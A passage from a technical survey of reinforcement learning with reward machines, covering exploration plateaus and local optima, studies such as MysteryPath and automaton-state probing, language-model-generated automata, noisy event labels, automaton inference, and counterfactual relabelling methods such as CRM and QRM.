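iterations, even with good starting conditions. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". Such a policy is on a plateau and not at a local optimum, because it does leave in the end, but in practice the two look the same.

Agents settle on poor behaviour partly because a softmax policy can become nearly deterministic while still poor, which makes $\pi(a \mid s)$ tiny for the better actions. Adding a multiple of $\sum_{s,a} \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the objective prevents this, because the penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this makes the number of iterations polynomial if the starting states cover the optimal policy's states well. Most practitioners instead use an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour more gently. The proof doesn't work for entropy, which stays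 bounded even when a probability reaches zero.

### Premature commitment

An agent that learns from samples can also get stuck because its policy determines which data it collects. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls this the problem of coverage, or making sure the data are sufficient to improve the policy.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows how an agent can fail at a choice between two actions. It uses the natural policy gradient, which changes each parameter in proportion to the advantage, regardless of how often the agent visits the state or how likely it is to choose the action. With exact advantages, this method converges quickly. With sampled rewards, the size of each update depends on the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is lower than both rewards, whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely, even if it is the worse one, so the agent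 tends to try it again. The paper proves that with a fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) generalises this with a "committal rate", which measures how quickly an algorithm would become certain of an action if it sampled nothing else. Suppose that after $t$ updates, the probability of trying anything else has fallen to $1/t^{\kappa}$. The probability of never trying anything else again is

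$$\prod_{t \geq 2} \left(1 - \frac{1}{t^{\kappa}}\right)$$

which is zero for $\kappa = 1$ but exactly 1/2 for $\kappa = 2$. In general, if the rate for some poor policy is above 1, the agent may converge to a poor policy.

Training on past successes can have a similar effect on language-model agents. *AgentEvolver* (2025) varied the share of training attempts that used advice from earlier experience. Agents trained with a larger share improved faster at first but ended up weaker, and a share of one half worked best.

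Tabular Q-learning recovers from settling on a poor action too early as long as exploration never stops, because its estimate of an action's value doesn't depend on how often the current policy chooses that action. The agent can correct a mistaken estimate whenever it tries the action again. A common way to keep exploring is $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise taking the action currently estimated to be best.

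Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the example with four two-way forks, and that the agent has learned that leaving at the first fork gives a reward of 1. It still takes the mission branch there with probability 0.05. At each later fork, both branches have an estimated value of zero, so an agent that breaks ties at random continues with probability 1/2. It therefore completes the mission about once in 160 episodes, and after a few hundred episodes the value of 10 has propagated back to the first fork. A policy-gradient agent that had reached $p = 0$ would never recover.

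With 20 forks, the first completion would take about 10 million episodes. Q-learning's convergence guarantee still holds, but it is of little practical use.

More random actions may not help an agent that uses a neural network. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm while it runs. The agent got stuck in poor policies, and raising $\epsilon$, the probability of taking a random action, to between 0.2 and 0.5 did not fix this.

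### An avoidable penalty that stopped learning

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that produced a trap of this kind. In the MysteryPath environment, an agent has to reach a visible goal along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it returns to the start. The path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to find the safe tiles by trial and error and remember them.

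The researchers used PPO to train six kinds of network: two standard recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), three newer designs with a fixed-size memory (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2), and a control network with no memory. They trained each network with no exploration bonus, with E3B, and with NovelD. E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD rewards the agent for moving to a less familiar observation that it has not yet seen in the episode. They ran each combination with ten random seeds, for 20 million steps per run in MysteryPath.

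The sparse version of the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The penalty version also subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path. This doesn't change the best possible return, because an agent that stays on the path is never penalised. The distractor version instead adds about 0.0008 whenever the agent returns to a tile it has already visited. Collecting this reward forever would be worth at most 0.16, so reaching the goal is still the best policy. The table gives the success rates.

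| Network | Sparse, no bonus | Sparse, E3B | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD | Distractor, no bonus | Distractor, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
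| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The penalty reduced success to zero for every network. For most of training, the typical agent stayed on the path and waited for the episode to end after 128 steps. Its policy was still highly random, but it chose only among moves it had learned were safe. In the runs where Malegaonkar and colleagues tracked the first success, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in an evaluation episode, while those with a bonus first reached it within 10,000 steps.

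Malegaonkar and colleagues call this a sampling failure, because the agent never received the reward of 1 and so had nothing to learn from. The failure also resembles the local optimum at the four forks, since an agent that explores slightly more incurs more penalties and gains nothing unless it also finds and remembers the rest of the path.

Both bonuses restored learning, although only the newer networks benefited much. NovelD worked even though its average bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty, so Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits, and the bonus for a newly discovered tile may have been larger than the penalty.

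The bonuses can also hurt performance. When the agent received a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached 0.75 without a bonus and 0.61 with E3B.

### Structural and potential sparsity

The study included two other environments. In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching one at a junction. GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about half the time without a bonus, no better than guessing, and at least 91% of the time with E3B. In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols and repeats them in reverse order, and neither bonus made much difference.

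A penalty for each move in MemoryS13 did not stop learning in the same way. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agent having nowhere to wait without a penalty, but their appendix describes an action that carries none. A simpler explanation is that guessing at the junction earns an average reward of 0.5, which easily exceeds the total penalty for getting there.

All three environments have sparse rewards, so reward frequency cannot explain why the bonuses had such different effects. Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to define two other kinds of sparsity.

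A reward is structurally sparse if an automaton can reproduce its expected return without recording all the history needed to predict the next observation and reward. In MysteryPath, a machine with a single non-terminal state can give a reward of 1 at the goal without tracking the path. The reward therefore gives the agent no direct reason to remember the path, and a bonus helps only if the network can already remember it well.

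A reward is potentially sparse if the immediate reward ranks actions badly. The test uses an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected immediate reward and breaks ties at random. If adding the discounted change in some potential function to the reward would improve this agent's choices, the reward is potentially sparse. Malegaonkar and colleagues apply this test only to rewards that are not structurally sparse.

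In a simplified version of MemoryS13, the agent starts with a choice of four actions, one of which lets it look at the object. None of the four earns an immediate reward. An agent that chooses among them at random looks only a quarter of the time and has an expected return of $\frac{3}{8}\gamma + \frac{1}{4}\gamma^2$, while an agent that always looks first gets $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, these returns are about 0.62 and 1. If a reward has neither kind of sparsity, choosing the action with the best immediate reward is provably optimal.

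By these definitions, the coffee task in the office is potentially sparse but not structurally sparse. Any automaton that reproduces the task's reward has to record whether the robot has coffee, but fetching the coffee earns no immediate reward.

### Agents that do not learn the task's state

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether agents learn the state of an automaton they cannot see. At each step, the agent chooses one symbol half the time, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees the symbols and gets a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even.

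Because Allchin knew each automaton, he or she could calculate the best achievable success rate. For parity this is 75%, because the agent can guarantee success if it controls the last symbol and otherwise has an even chance. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best achievable rate. A second measurement, a probe, tested whether a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from the agent's network.

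A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, scored 0.66 on parity, and the probe found almost no information about the state. Five times as much training made no difference. On another task, deciding whether a binary number was divisible by 3, A2C also started near the level of random play, and its learning curve at first looked like the one for parity. But on this task the extra training got the agent off the plateau, raising its score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe could then read the state.

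Parity is hard even though random play succeeds half the time. One random symbol after the agent's choice makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about that choice. If the agent's later choices don't depend on the symbols it has seen since, the expected learning signal for an early choice halves with each later step. After ten steps, it is at most about 0.001 of its original bound.

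Allchin distinguishes a perception gap, where the probe cannot recover the state, from a planning gap, where the probe can recover it but the agent still acts poorly. A task that required the sequence to end in 1000 showed a planning gap, since the probe recovered the state easily but the agent scored only 0.41. A task based on product barcodes showed a perception gap, since the agent also did poorly but the probe's accuracy was close to chance. Reward alone was not enough to distinguish these failures.

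An agent might also earn a high reward through a shortcut, without learning the state, but this was rare. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata and found a perception gap in 106, but only two of those agents reached 85% of the best possible reward.

Results were less stable in a small test where a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to make a binary number divisible by 7. A policy that remembered only the last symbol could earn 71% of the best return. All six runs spent time on a plateau at 47–68%, which such a policy would be enough to reach. Five then climbed to about the best return, but four of them collapsed to below random play and the fifth fell back to the plateau. Allchin probed two of the collapsed models and could still read the state from them, so they had not simply lost that information.

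Giving the agent the automaton's state as an input, as in a product MDP, lets it observe its progress through the task, but it still has to learn what to do in each state.

### Diagnosing a flat learning curve

An automaton makes it easier to find out why learning has stopped, even if the agent doesn't use it for training. The designer can run it alongside the agent and log three things:

1. The share of episodes that reach each automaton state.
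2. The success rate on the original task, without any bonuses or payments for progress.
3. The policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, averaged separately over the steps spent in each automaton state. It is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely.

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern.

| Automaton states reached | Success rate | Entropy | Likely cause |
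|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always only the initial state, from the beginning of training | Zero | Near its maximum | A plateau, with the agent still acting almost at random |
| One subgoal often, but never the next | Zero | High after that subgoal | A plateau in one stage of the task |
| Later states early in training, but no longer | Zero or falling | Low, or high among safe actions | A local optimum, where a penalty or easier reward outweighs the task |
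| Different states in runs with different random seeds | Flat, at different levels | Near zero early in training | Premature commitment |
| More subgoals than before | Flat, while the return with bonuses rises | Any | The agent collects bonuses without completing the task |
| All the states needed for success | Above zero but flat | Any | A planning gap, or a perception gap if the agent cannot see the automaton's state |

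Entropy alone can be a misleading measure of exploration. In MysteryPath, it stayed high after the agents had stopped exploring, and the number of steps off the path was a better indicator. Averaging entropy over the whole task can also hide a stage in which the agent always makes the same choice.

Making the agent take the mission branch slightly more often and measuring its return over many episodes can help confirm the diagnosis. At the four forks, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the return from 1 to about 0.82, which indicates a local optimum. Without the reward for leaving, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the return from 0.001 to 0.016, which indicates a plateau. Detecting such a small increase takes thousands of episodes.

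If the environment is a simulator, the designer can also start some episodes in later automaton states. If the agent then learns the later stages and afterwards improves from the normal start, it was missing data from those stages. If it still fails from a state one step before completion, the problem is more likely to be in the labelling function, the agent's inputs or the learning algorithm.

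## Obtaining an automaton for the task

A designer usually chooses events that the agent can detect, writes a formula over them, uses software to translate the formula into an automaton, and inspects the resulting graph before training. A language model can do some of this work, and a program can also infer an automaton from the agent's experience.

### Choosing the events

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the events, and the rules in its prompt would suit a human designer too. Each event should be something the task mentions directly, such as an action to complete or a state to reach or avoid. Events should distinguish between objects only where the tasks do. No event should be the negation of another. Events should not count anything, because the automaton already records progress.

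One of their environments, GeoGrid, is an 8 by 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Five events are enough to express all its tasks: the agent is on something red, green or blue, or on a circle or a triangle. The language model sometimes output a different set, such as one event per object, but in every run the set was enough to express all the tasks.

The agent must also detect the events. In a second environment, a robot arm handles a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, and a vision-language model labels the camera images. The model was right 99.3% of the time about whether the cube was in the drawer, but only 74.6% about whether the drawer was open and 59.0% about whether the window was fully open. The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right more often, 63.9% of the time. The model was right about the locks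 at least 97% of the time because a locked handle turns red, which makes it easier to recognize.

Events also differ in how long they last. "The drawer is open" stays true until something changes it, while "the agent picked up a ball" is true for a single step. Confusing the two can cause double counting. If the office robot is at the coffee machine and walks into a wall, it stays in place and produces the label $\{c\}$ twice in a row. An automaton for fetching two coffees must therefore require the robot to leave the machine between them.

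### From a formula to a graph

Suppose the office robot must fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, and then go to the office. With $m$ for "at the mail room", the formula is

$$\big(\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ (c \land (\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ o))\big) \land \big(\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ (m \land (\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ o))\big)$$

Software can translate this by working out what remains of the formula after each label. When the robot reaches the coffee machine, the coffee half shrinks to $\lnot d\ \mathsf{until}\ o$. The mail half already requires a later visit to the office, so it is all that remains. Histories that leave equivalent formulas share an automaton state, which gives four open states:

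| State | Events that make progress | Transitions to success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fetched | Coffee machine, mail room | 3 |
| Has coffee | Mail room | 2 |
| Has mail | Coffee machine | 2 |
| Has both | Office | 1 |

A decoration leads from any of these states to failure. The graph has two paths to success, one for each order of fetching. Software can find the sink states by following the transitions backwards from success. Any state it never reaches is a sink.

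An unexpected sink often indicates a mistake in the formula. For example, a designer might add $\lnot o\ \mathsf{until}\ c$ to stop the robot from going to the office too early. The robot would then fail permanently if it walked through the office on its way to the coffee machine.

### Transitions that can never happen

The distances in the table are correct only because no cell has two events. The formula also allows the label $\{c, m, o\}$, which means the robot is in all three places at once and satisfies the formula immediately. If the software includes all 16 combinations of the four events, it adds a direct transition to success from every open state, so every distance falls to 1.

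The example reward machine that Parac, Nodari and colleagues use for the coffee task has such a transition. They measure progress as the number of automaton states minus the distance to success, which is $4 - 1 = 3$ both before and after the robot fetches coffee, so fetching the coffee does not count as progress. To prevent this, the designer can give the software a list of the possible labels. In the office, the only five are the empty label and one for each event.

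Other transitions are impossible for physical reasons. The robot arm has to unlock the drawer before opening it, even if the task only mentions opening it. Parac, Ardon and colleagues include such constraints in their prompt, and the language model adds a state for the unlocked drawer. The distance to success then includes the unlocking step, and a mistaken "open" label cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. An agent can also learn from experience which transitions it can achieve.

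### Partial orders and the size of the automaton

A designer could simplify the coffee-and-mail task by requiring coffee first. That removes one state, but a robot that starts next to the mail room must walk away and come back later. If the coffee machine is temporarily out of reach, the robot cannot make any progress.

An unnecessary order also slows exploration. In the earlier example, an agent that finds each of four subgoals with probability 0.1 per episode needs about 40 episodes in a fixed order. If any order is allowed, the chances are independent and the agent learns at most one new subgoal per episode, the expected number is

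$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^4} + \frac{1}{1-0.9^3} + \frac{1}{1-0.9^2} + \frac{1}{1-0.9} \approx 22$$

The disadvantage is a larger automaton. With $n$ subgoals in a fixed order, it needs $n + 1$ states, not counting failure. If any order is allowed, it needs one state for every subset of completed subgoals, or $2^n$. One GeoGrid task is to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. The automaton for this partial order needs 10 states, compared with 7 for a fixed order and 64 for no order. A designer should therefore include the orderings the task requires and no others.

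Automata can grow for other reasons too. Combining the automata for separate requirements multiplies their sizes, so three four-state automata can produce one with 64 states. A requirement that the tenth-to-last label contained "coffee" needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, because the automaton must record which of the last ten labels contained it.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) notes that the automata used in endless tasks grow double-exponentially in the worst case. Growth of the form $2^{2^n}$ passes four billion at $n = 5$. Tracking each requirement in its own small automaton avoids building the full graph, but the agent may still have to learn what to do in each combination of states.

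### Automata written by language models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to write reward machines from a text description and an image of the environment. One copy of the model proposes a machine and another criticises it over several rounds. A person can take over as the critic. The output consists of the automaton, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up the blue key". The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned about similar instructions in other tasks.

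They tested the machines on three difficult grid tasks with keys and locked doors. A deep Q-learning agent with the generated machines earned almost the maximum reward. Without them, the same agent made no progress, even with a curiosity bonus. A language model that chose the actions itself also made no progress. In a world similar to Minecraft, PPO with a generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond.

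People had to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of tasks:

- In one key task, the machine had no transition for dropping the key. The corrected version returns to the previous state and takes back the 0.1 that the agent earned for picking it up.
- In KeyCorridor, one of the three difficult grid tasks, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors and entering new rooms.
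- In robot manipulation, the rewards created a local optimum in which the robot grasped an object but did not move it to its destination. A person changed the size of the rewards and left the events alone.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured how often generated machines are correct. They ran a language model, Gemma-4-31B, ten times on each of 12 tasks and compared its machines with expert-written ones on successful label sequences of up to 15 steps. When the model wrote one machine for the whole task, 87 of 120 were correct. The incorrect ones included all 30 attempts at three tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as opening both the drawer and the window.

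The model did much better when it wrote a separate machine for each independent part of the task and software combined them. All 120 results were correct, because combining the parts automatically produces every valid order. When the model also chose the events, 114 were correct. The other six were malformed in ways that software can detect, such as one label leading to two different states.

These tests show that a vision-language model can replace a hand-written labelling function. The method in *RM-VLM* needs only images, and it queries the vision-language model about one event at a time. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' Python code needs the simulator's internal state, which a real robot doesn't have. The tests don't show that the whole process works without an expert, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained their policies with the expert-written machines.

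Using the same model to judge the whole task worked much worse. When the task was to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, agents succeeded every time with the reward machine, 31% of the time when the model estimated overall progress, and 14% of the time when it judged only whether the task was complete. When the task was to put the cube in the drawer, the rates were 87%, 6% and 2%.

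However, the agents in this comparison learned from recorded data. In GeoGrid, the policy that collected the data headed for the next useful object 70% of the time, so the agents did not have to find the subgoals by exploring. Labelling also took more compute than training, at 30 to 125 GPU-hours per environment compared with 2.5 to 8.5 per training run, although the same labels can be reused for several tasks.

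### What wrong labels do

If the coffee sensor gives a false alarm, the automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, with no transition back, and the robot heads for the office empty-handed. It then receives a reward of 1 for a delivery it never made, plus any reward for reaching the coffee machine. A missed detection does less harm because the robot can go back to the machine. The robot can also learn the wrong behaviour from systematic errors, such as visiting a printer that its camera always mistakes for the coffee machine.

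Even a good sensor makes such errors often. Parac, Nodari and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is 99% accurate both at the machine and away from it. Only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, so if the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a detection is correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \cdot \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

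Over 100 steps away from the machine, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

The agent can keep a belief, a probability for each automaton state, instead of trusting each label. After the detection above, Parac, Nodari and colleagues' method gives a probability of about 0.65 that the robot has coffee and 0.35 that it does not. The policy takes these probabilities as input in place of a single automaton state.

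The version in *RM-VLM* also uses knowledge of which labels are plausible. Let $b_t(u)$ be the belief in state $u$ and $\tilde{L}$ the reported label. The new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(u') \propto \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_{L\,:\,\delta_u(u,L) = u'} P(L \mid u)\, P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$$

where $P(L \mid u)$ is how likely the true label $L$ is in state $u$, and $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$ describes the detector's errors.

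For example, suppose the task is to reach a red object in GeoGrid. The detector reports each true event with probability 0.9 and each false one with probability 0.05. If it reports "red" without a shape, the belief in success rises only to 0.06, because every red object is a circle or a triangle. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief rises to 0.84.

The agent's reward is the change in the machine's expected total reward so far. If success is worth 1, a report of "red" alone earns the agent 0.06 instead of 1, and the agent loses some of that if later labels lower the belief.

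The table gives success rates from *RM-VLM* for the robot arm. "Simple belief" ignores which labels are plausible, and "perfect labels" come from the simulator.

| Task | Labels trusted | Simple belief | Full belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
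| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Only the full-belief version used machines with the extra states for unlocking, so the improvement comes partly from those states. Closing and locking remained difficult because the labels for a closed drawer and window were the least reliable. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same kind of reward, so how much wrong labels hurt performance also depends on the algorithm.

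The labels in GeoGrid were almost perfect, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues deliberately added errors. When they flipped each event with probability 0.02, the agent that trusted the labels had the wrong automaton state in 46% of episodes of the six-object task. Its success rate was 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the agent using the full belief and zero for the one using the simple belief. At a flip probability of 0.05, the agent using the full belief still had a success rate of 0.52.

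The method needs an estimate of the detector's error rates, which requires some correctly labelled data. When the true flip probability was 0.05, assuming half that value did no harm, but assuming twice that value reduced success to zero.

### Inferring the automaton from experience

If nobody can describe the task, a program can look for an automaton that fits the agent's traces. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues did this in *DeepSynth* for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use ladders and a rope and jump over a skull before earning 100 points for a key. An image-segmentation program finds the objects on the screen, and an event occurs when the player's character overlaps one of them. A trace of these events might contain "middle ladder", "rope" and "right ladder".

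A solver looks for an automaton that fits the trace, starting with one state and adding one at a time until it succeeds. The smallest automaton may be too permissive, since a single state can accept events in any order, so the algorithm also rejects automata that allow short event sequences that never occurred in the trace. The agent trains a separate neural network for each automaton state and receives extra reward for discovering new objects. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that this approach reduced the number of training iterations by two orders of magnitude compared with existing methods.

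This kind of inference can be circular. An automaton would help the agent find the reward, but learning which events lead to the reward requires traces that contain it. In the example with four subgoals, the first such trace takes 10,000 episodes on average. DeepSynth instead learns from traces without reward, which Hasanbeig and colleagues consider essential in games like this one. The resulting automaton records the order in which the agent has met objects so far, which may differ from what the task requires.

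*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a labelling function. The transitions in a symbolic reward machine have conditions on the raw observation, such as $5 \leq x < 6$ and $5 \leq y < 6$ for being inside a room. The user can provide these conditions or only a template with unknown bounds. A solver then finds the bounds, transitions and rewards together, using as few states as possible. It searches again whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward.

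In a version of OfficeWorld with discrete positions, agents with learned machines reached the best possible performance. With continuous positions, the learned boundaries of one room were off by at most about 0.002. The policies were good but not optimal, even when the agent was given the correct machine. The tests used low-dimensional observations, such as positions and speeds. Rectangular conditions like these would be much less useful for images, where the same object can appear in many different pixels.

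Krug and Neider's method also depends on the agent finding rewards. A one-state machine that always outputs zero fits every trace without reward, so the solver does not need to add a state until the agent receives a nonzero reward. Their main office task gave rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in order, so reaching the first was enough to produce a useful trace. The proof that the method finds an equivalent machine requires the agent to observe every possible state sequence infinitely often.

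Noisy labels make it harder to decide when to search for a new machine, because a surprising trace may only contain a sensor error. Parac, Nodari and colleagues compare the agent's belief at the end of each episode with the actual outcome, which they assume the agent knows. If a successful episode ends with a belief of 0.5 in success, the error is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the belief is 0.01, the error is about 4.6. The program learns a new machine when the average error passes a threshold.

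A successful agent also produces less varied data, because it keeps following nearly the same path. Parac, Nodari and colleagues therefore add artificial traces from the current machine, including failures and unfinished attempts. Their learned machines performed about as well as handcrafted ones.

### Learned progress without a visible automaton

Brozovich and colleagues replace the automaton with a neural network called the predictor. It takes the whole history as input and estimates the probability that the current policy will complete the task later in the episode. The policy receives the current state and the output of the predictor's second-to-last layer, which acts as a learned record of progress. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, this method outperformed automaton-based baselines. It can also handle tasks that no finite automaton can represent, such as performing one action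 any number of times and then another the same number of times.

The designer cannot inspect this record for distances or sink states. Brozovich and colleagues prove that it can replace the automaton state if, in every environment state, the success probabilities of different automaton states differ by more than four times the predictor's error. Some tasks violate this condition. For example, a robot with only coffee and a robot with only mail may be equally likely to succeed from the same cell, although they need to go to different places.

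Sparse rewards make the condition harder to meet. In the four-subgoal example, an exploring agent succeeds with probability 0.0001 from the start and 0.001 after the first subgoal. To distinguish these stages, the predictor would need an error below about 0.0002.

The policy learns with a version of GRPO that replaces each reward $R$ with $\exp(\beta R)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant, to give more weight to rare successes. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO's normalisation cancels this change, and a group of failed attempts still gives no gradient.

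## Reusing each step for every stage of the task

The agent can use the automaton to learn more from each step. Ordinary learning on the product MDP updates the estimates only for the automaton state the agent is in. But the automaton exists only in software, and the office robot moves in the same way whether or not it has coffee. After each step, the agent can therefore work out what would have followed from the same step if the automaton had been in a different state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM).

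### One step, several training examples

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$. For every non-terminal automaton state $\bar{u} \in U$, it looks up the next automaton state and the reward:

$$\bar{u}' = \delta_u(\bar{u}, L(s,a,s')), \qquad \bar{r} = \delta_r(\bar{u}, L(s,a,s'))$$

It then applies the usual Q-learning update to each of these examples:

$$q(s,\bar{u},a) \leftarrow q(s,\bar{u},a) + \alpha \left[ \bar{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',\bar{u}',a') - q(s,\bar{u},a) \right]$$

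If $\bar{u}'$ is terminal, the term with the maximum is zero. With ten non-terminal automaton states, each step gives ten training examples, of which one is the step as it happened and the other nine are relabelled copies.

For example, suppose the office robot starts in cell (4, 6) without coffee and goes down twice to the office. Its last step gives two examples:

| Automaton state | Next automaton state | Reward | Entry after the update |
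|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee, as it happened) | $u_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee, relabelled) | success | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot has begun to learn how to deliver coffee, even though it has never carried any. If it takes the same walk again, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of going down from (4, 6) with coffee rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.23$. When the robot later finds the coffee machine by chance and returns to (4, 6), it already prefers the route to the office.

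The value also reaches the first stage sooner. Without CRM, going left for the coffee had a value of zero until the fourth delivery, when it rose to about 0.05. With CRM, it reaches that value on the robot's second trip to the machine, after a single delivery.

### When relabelling is valid

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every combined state infinitely often. The standard proof for Q-learning still applies because each relabelled example is a fair sample of what would happen in its automaton state:

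$$p(\langle s', \bar{u}' \rangle \mid \langle s, \bar{u} \rangle, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)$$

This equation holds because a reward machine does not alter the environment's dynamics, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states. If the robot moved more slowly when carrying coffee, the effects of its actions would no longer depend on its position alone. Relabelling an empty-handed walk as a delivery would then teach the robot the wrong speed. Adding the robot's load to the environment state would fix the dynamics, but CRM could then no longer relabel an empty-handed walk as a delivery.

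Hidden information causes a similar problem. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that if the agent sees only part of the environment, a step may be possible in one automaton state but not in another. Suppose a button unlocks a door, the agent cannot see whether the door is locked, and the automaton records whether the agent has pressed the button. If the agent presses the button and walks through the door, relabelling that step as if it had not pressed the button would teach it that it can walk through locked doors.

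*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to keep part of the benefit in such cases. In its environments, a particular sequence of events permanently changes the dynamics, and an automaton tracks whether this has happened. The agent relabels a step only for automaton states with the same dynamics as the current state, so the relabeled examples remain valid.

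### One value function or several

CRM developed from an earlier method by the same group, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). Both methods use each step to update the values for every automaton state, but QRM keeps a separate value function $q_u(s,a)$ for each automaton state, while CRM uses a single function $q(s,u,a)$ that takes the automaton state as an input. The two methods are identical when the values are stored in a table, because the separate tables hold the same entries as one large table.

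QRM and CRM differ when neural networks replace the table. QRM needs one network per automaton state, while CRM needs only one and stores the relabelled steps in the replay buffer, the memory of past steps from which the network learns. However, CRM's network may have to be larger. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' comparison, CRM used three layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's networks, which each had six layers of 64 units.

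### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with ordinary learning on the product MDP, so both agents knew the automaton state. They also tested each method with reward shaping, which adds a reward based on changes in the automaton state without changing which policy is best.

In the office, the agent had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four marked places, all without breaking decorations. It switched to the next task after every episode, and CRM relabelled each step for every automaton state of all four tasks. Over 60 runs, agents with CRM quickly learned to do all the tasks optimally and far outperformed ordinary Q-learning. Shaping improved both methods. When the agent learned only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did better than Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

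The Q-values in these tests started at 2, although completing a delivery gave a reward of only 1. These optimistic starting values encourage the agent to try new actions, as in the exploration methods of Koenig and Simmons. They may also explain some of CRM's advantage, because one step onto a decoration corrects the inflated value of that move at every stage, while ordinary Q-learning has to make the same mistake once per stage.

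The Minecraft-like environment is a grid where the agent collects materials and uses them to make things. To make a bridge, for example, it must get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The researchers used ten tasks and ran six trials on each of ten random maps. CRM's advantage was much larger than in the office, and shaping again helped. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe ordinary Q-learning as hopeless there because rewards are so sparse.

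Water world tests the method with continuous states. Coloured balls bounce around a box, and the agent steers its own ball to touch them in a given order. In the hardest tasks, the agent fails if it touches a ball of the wrong colour. The agents used double DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, on ten random maps with two trials per map. CRM performed best when the agent learned all ten tasks, and it found better policies when the agent learned only one of the strictly ordered tasks. But shaping made every method worse in the ten-task test.

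These comparisons count environment steps, not computation. In water world, ordinary learning trained on 32 examples per step, while CRM trained on 32 per step for each automaton state. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training. A control in which the ordinary agent replayed more of its own steps would separate this effect from the benefit of reusing each step for every stage.

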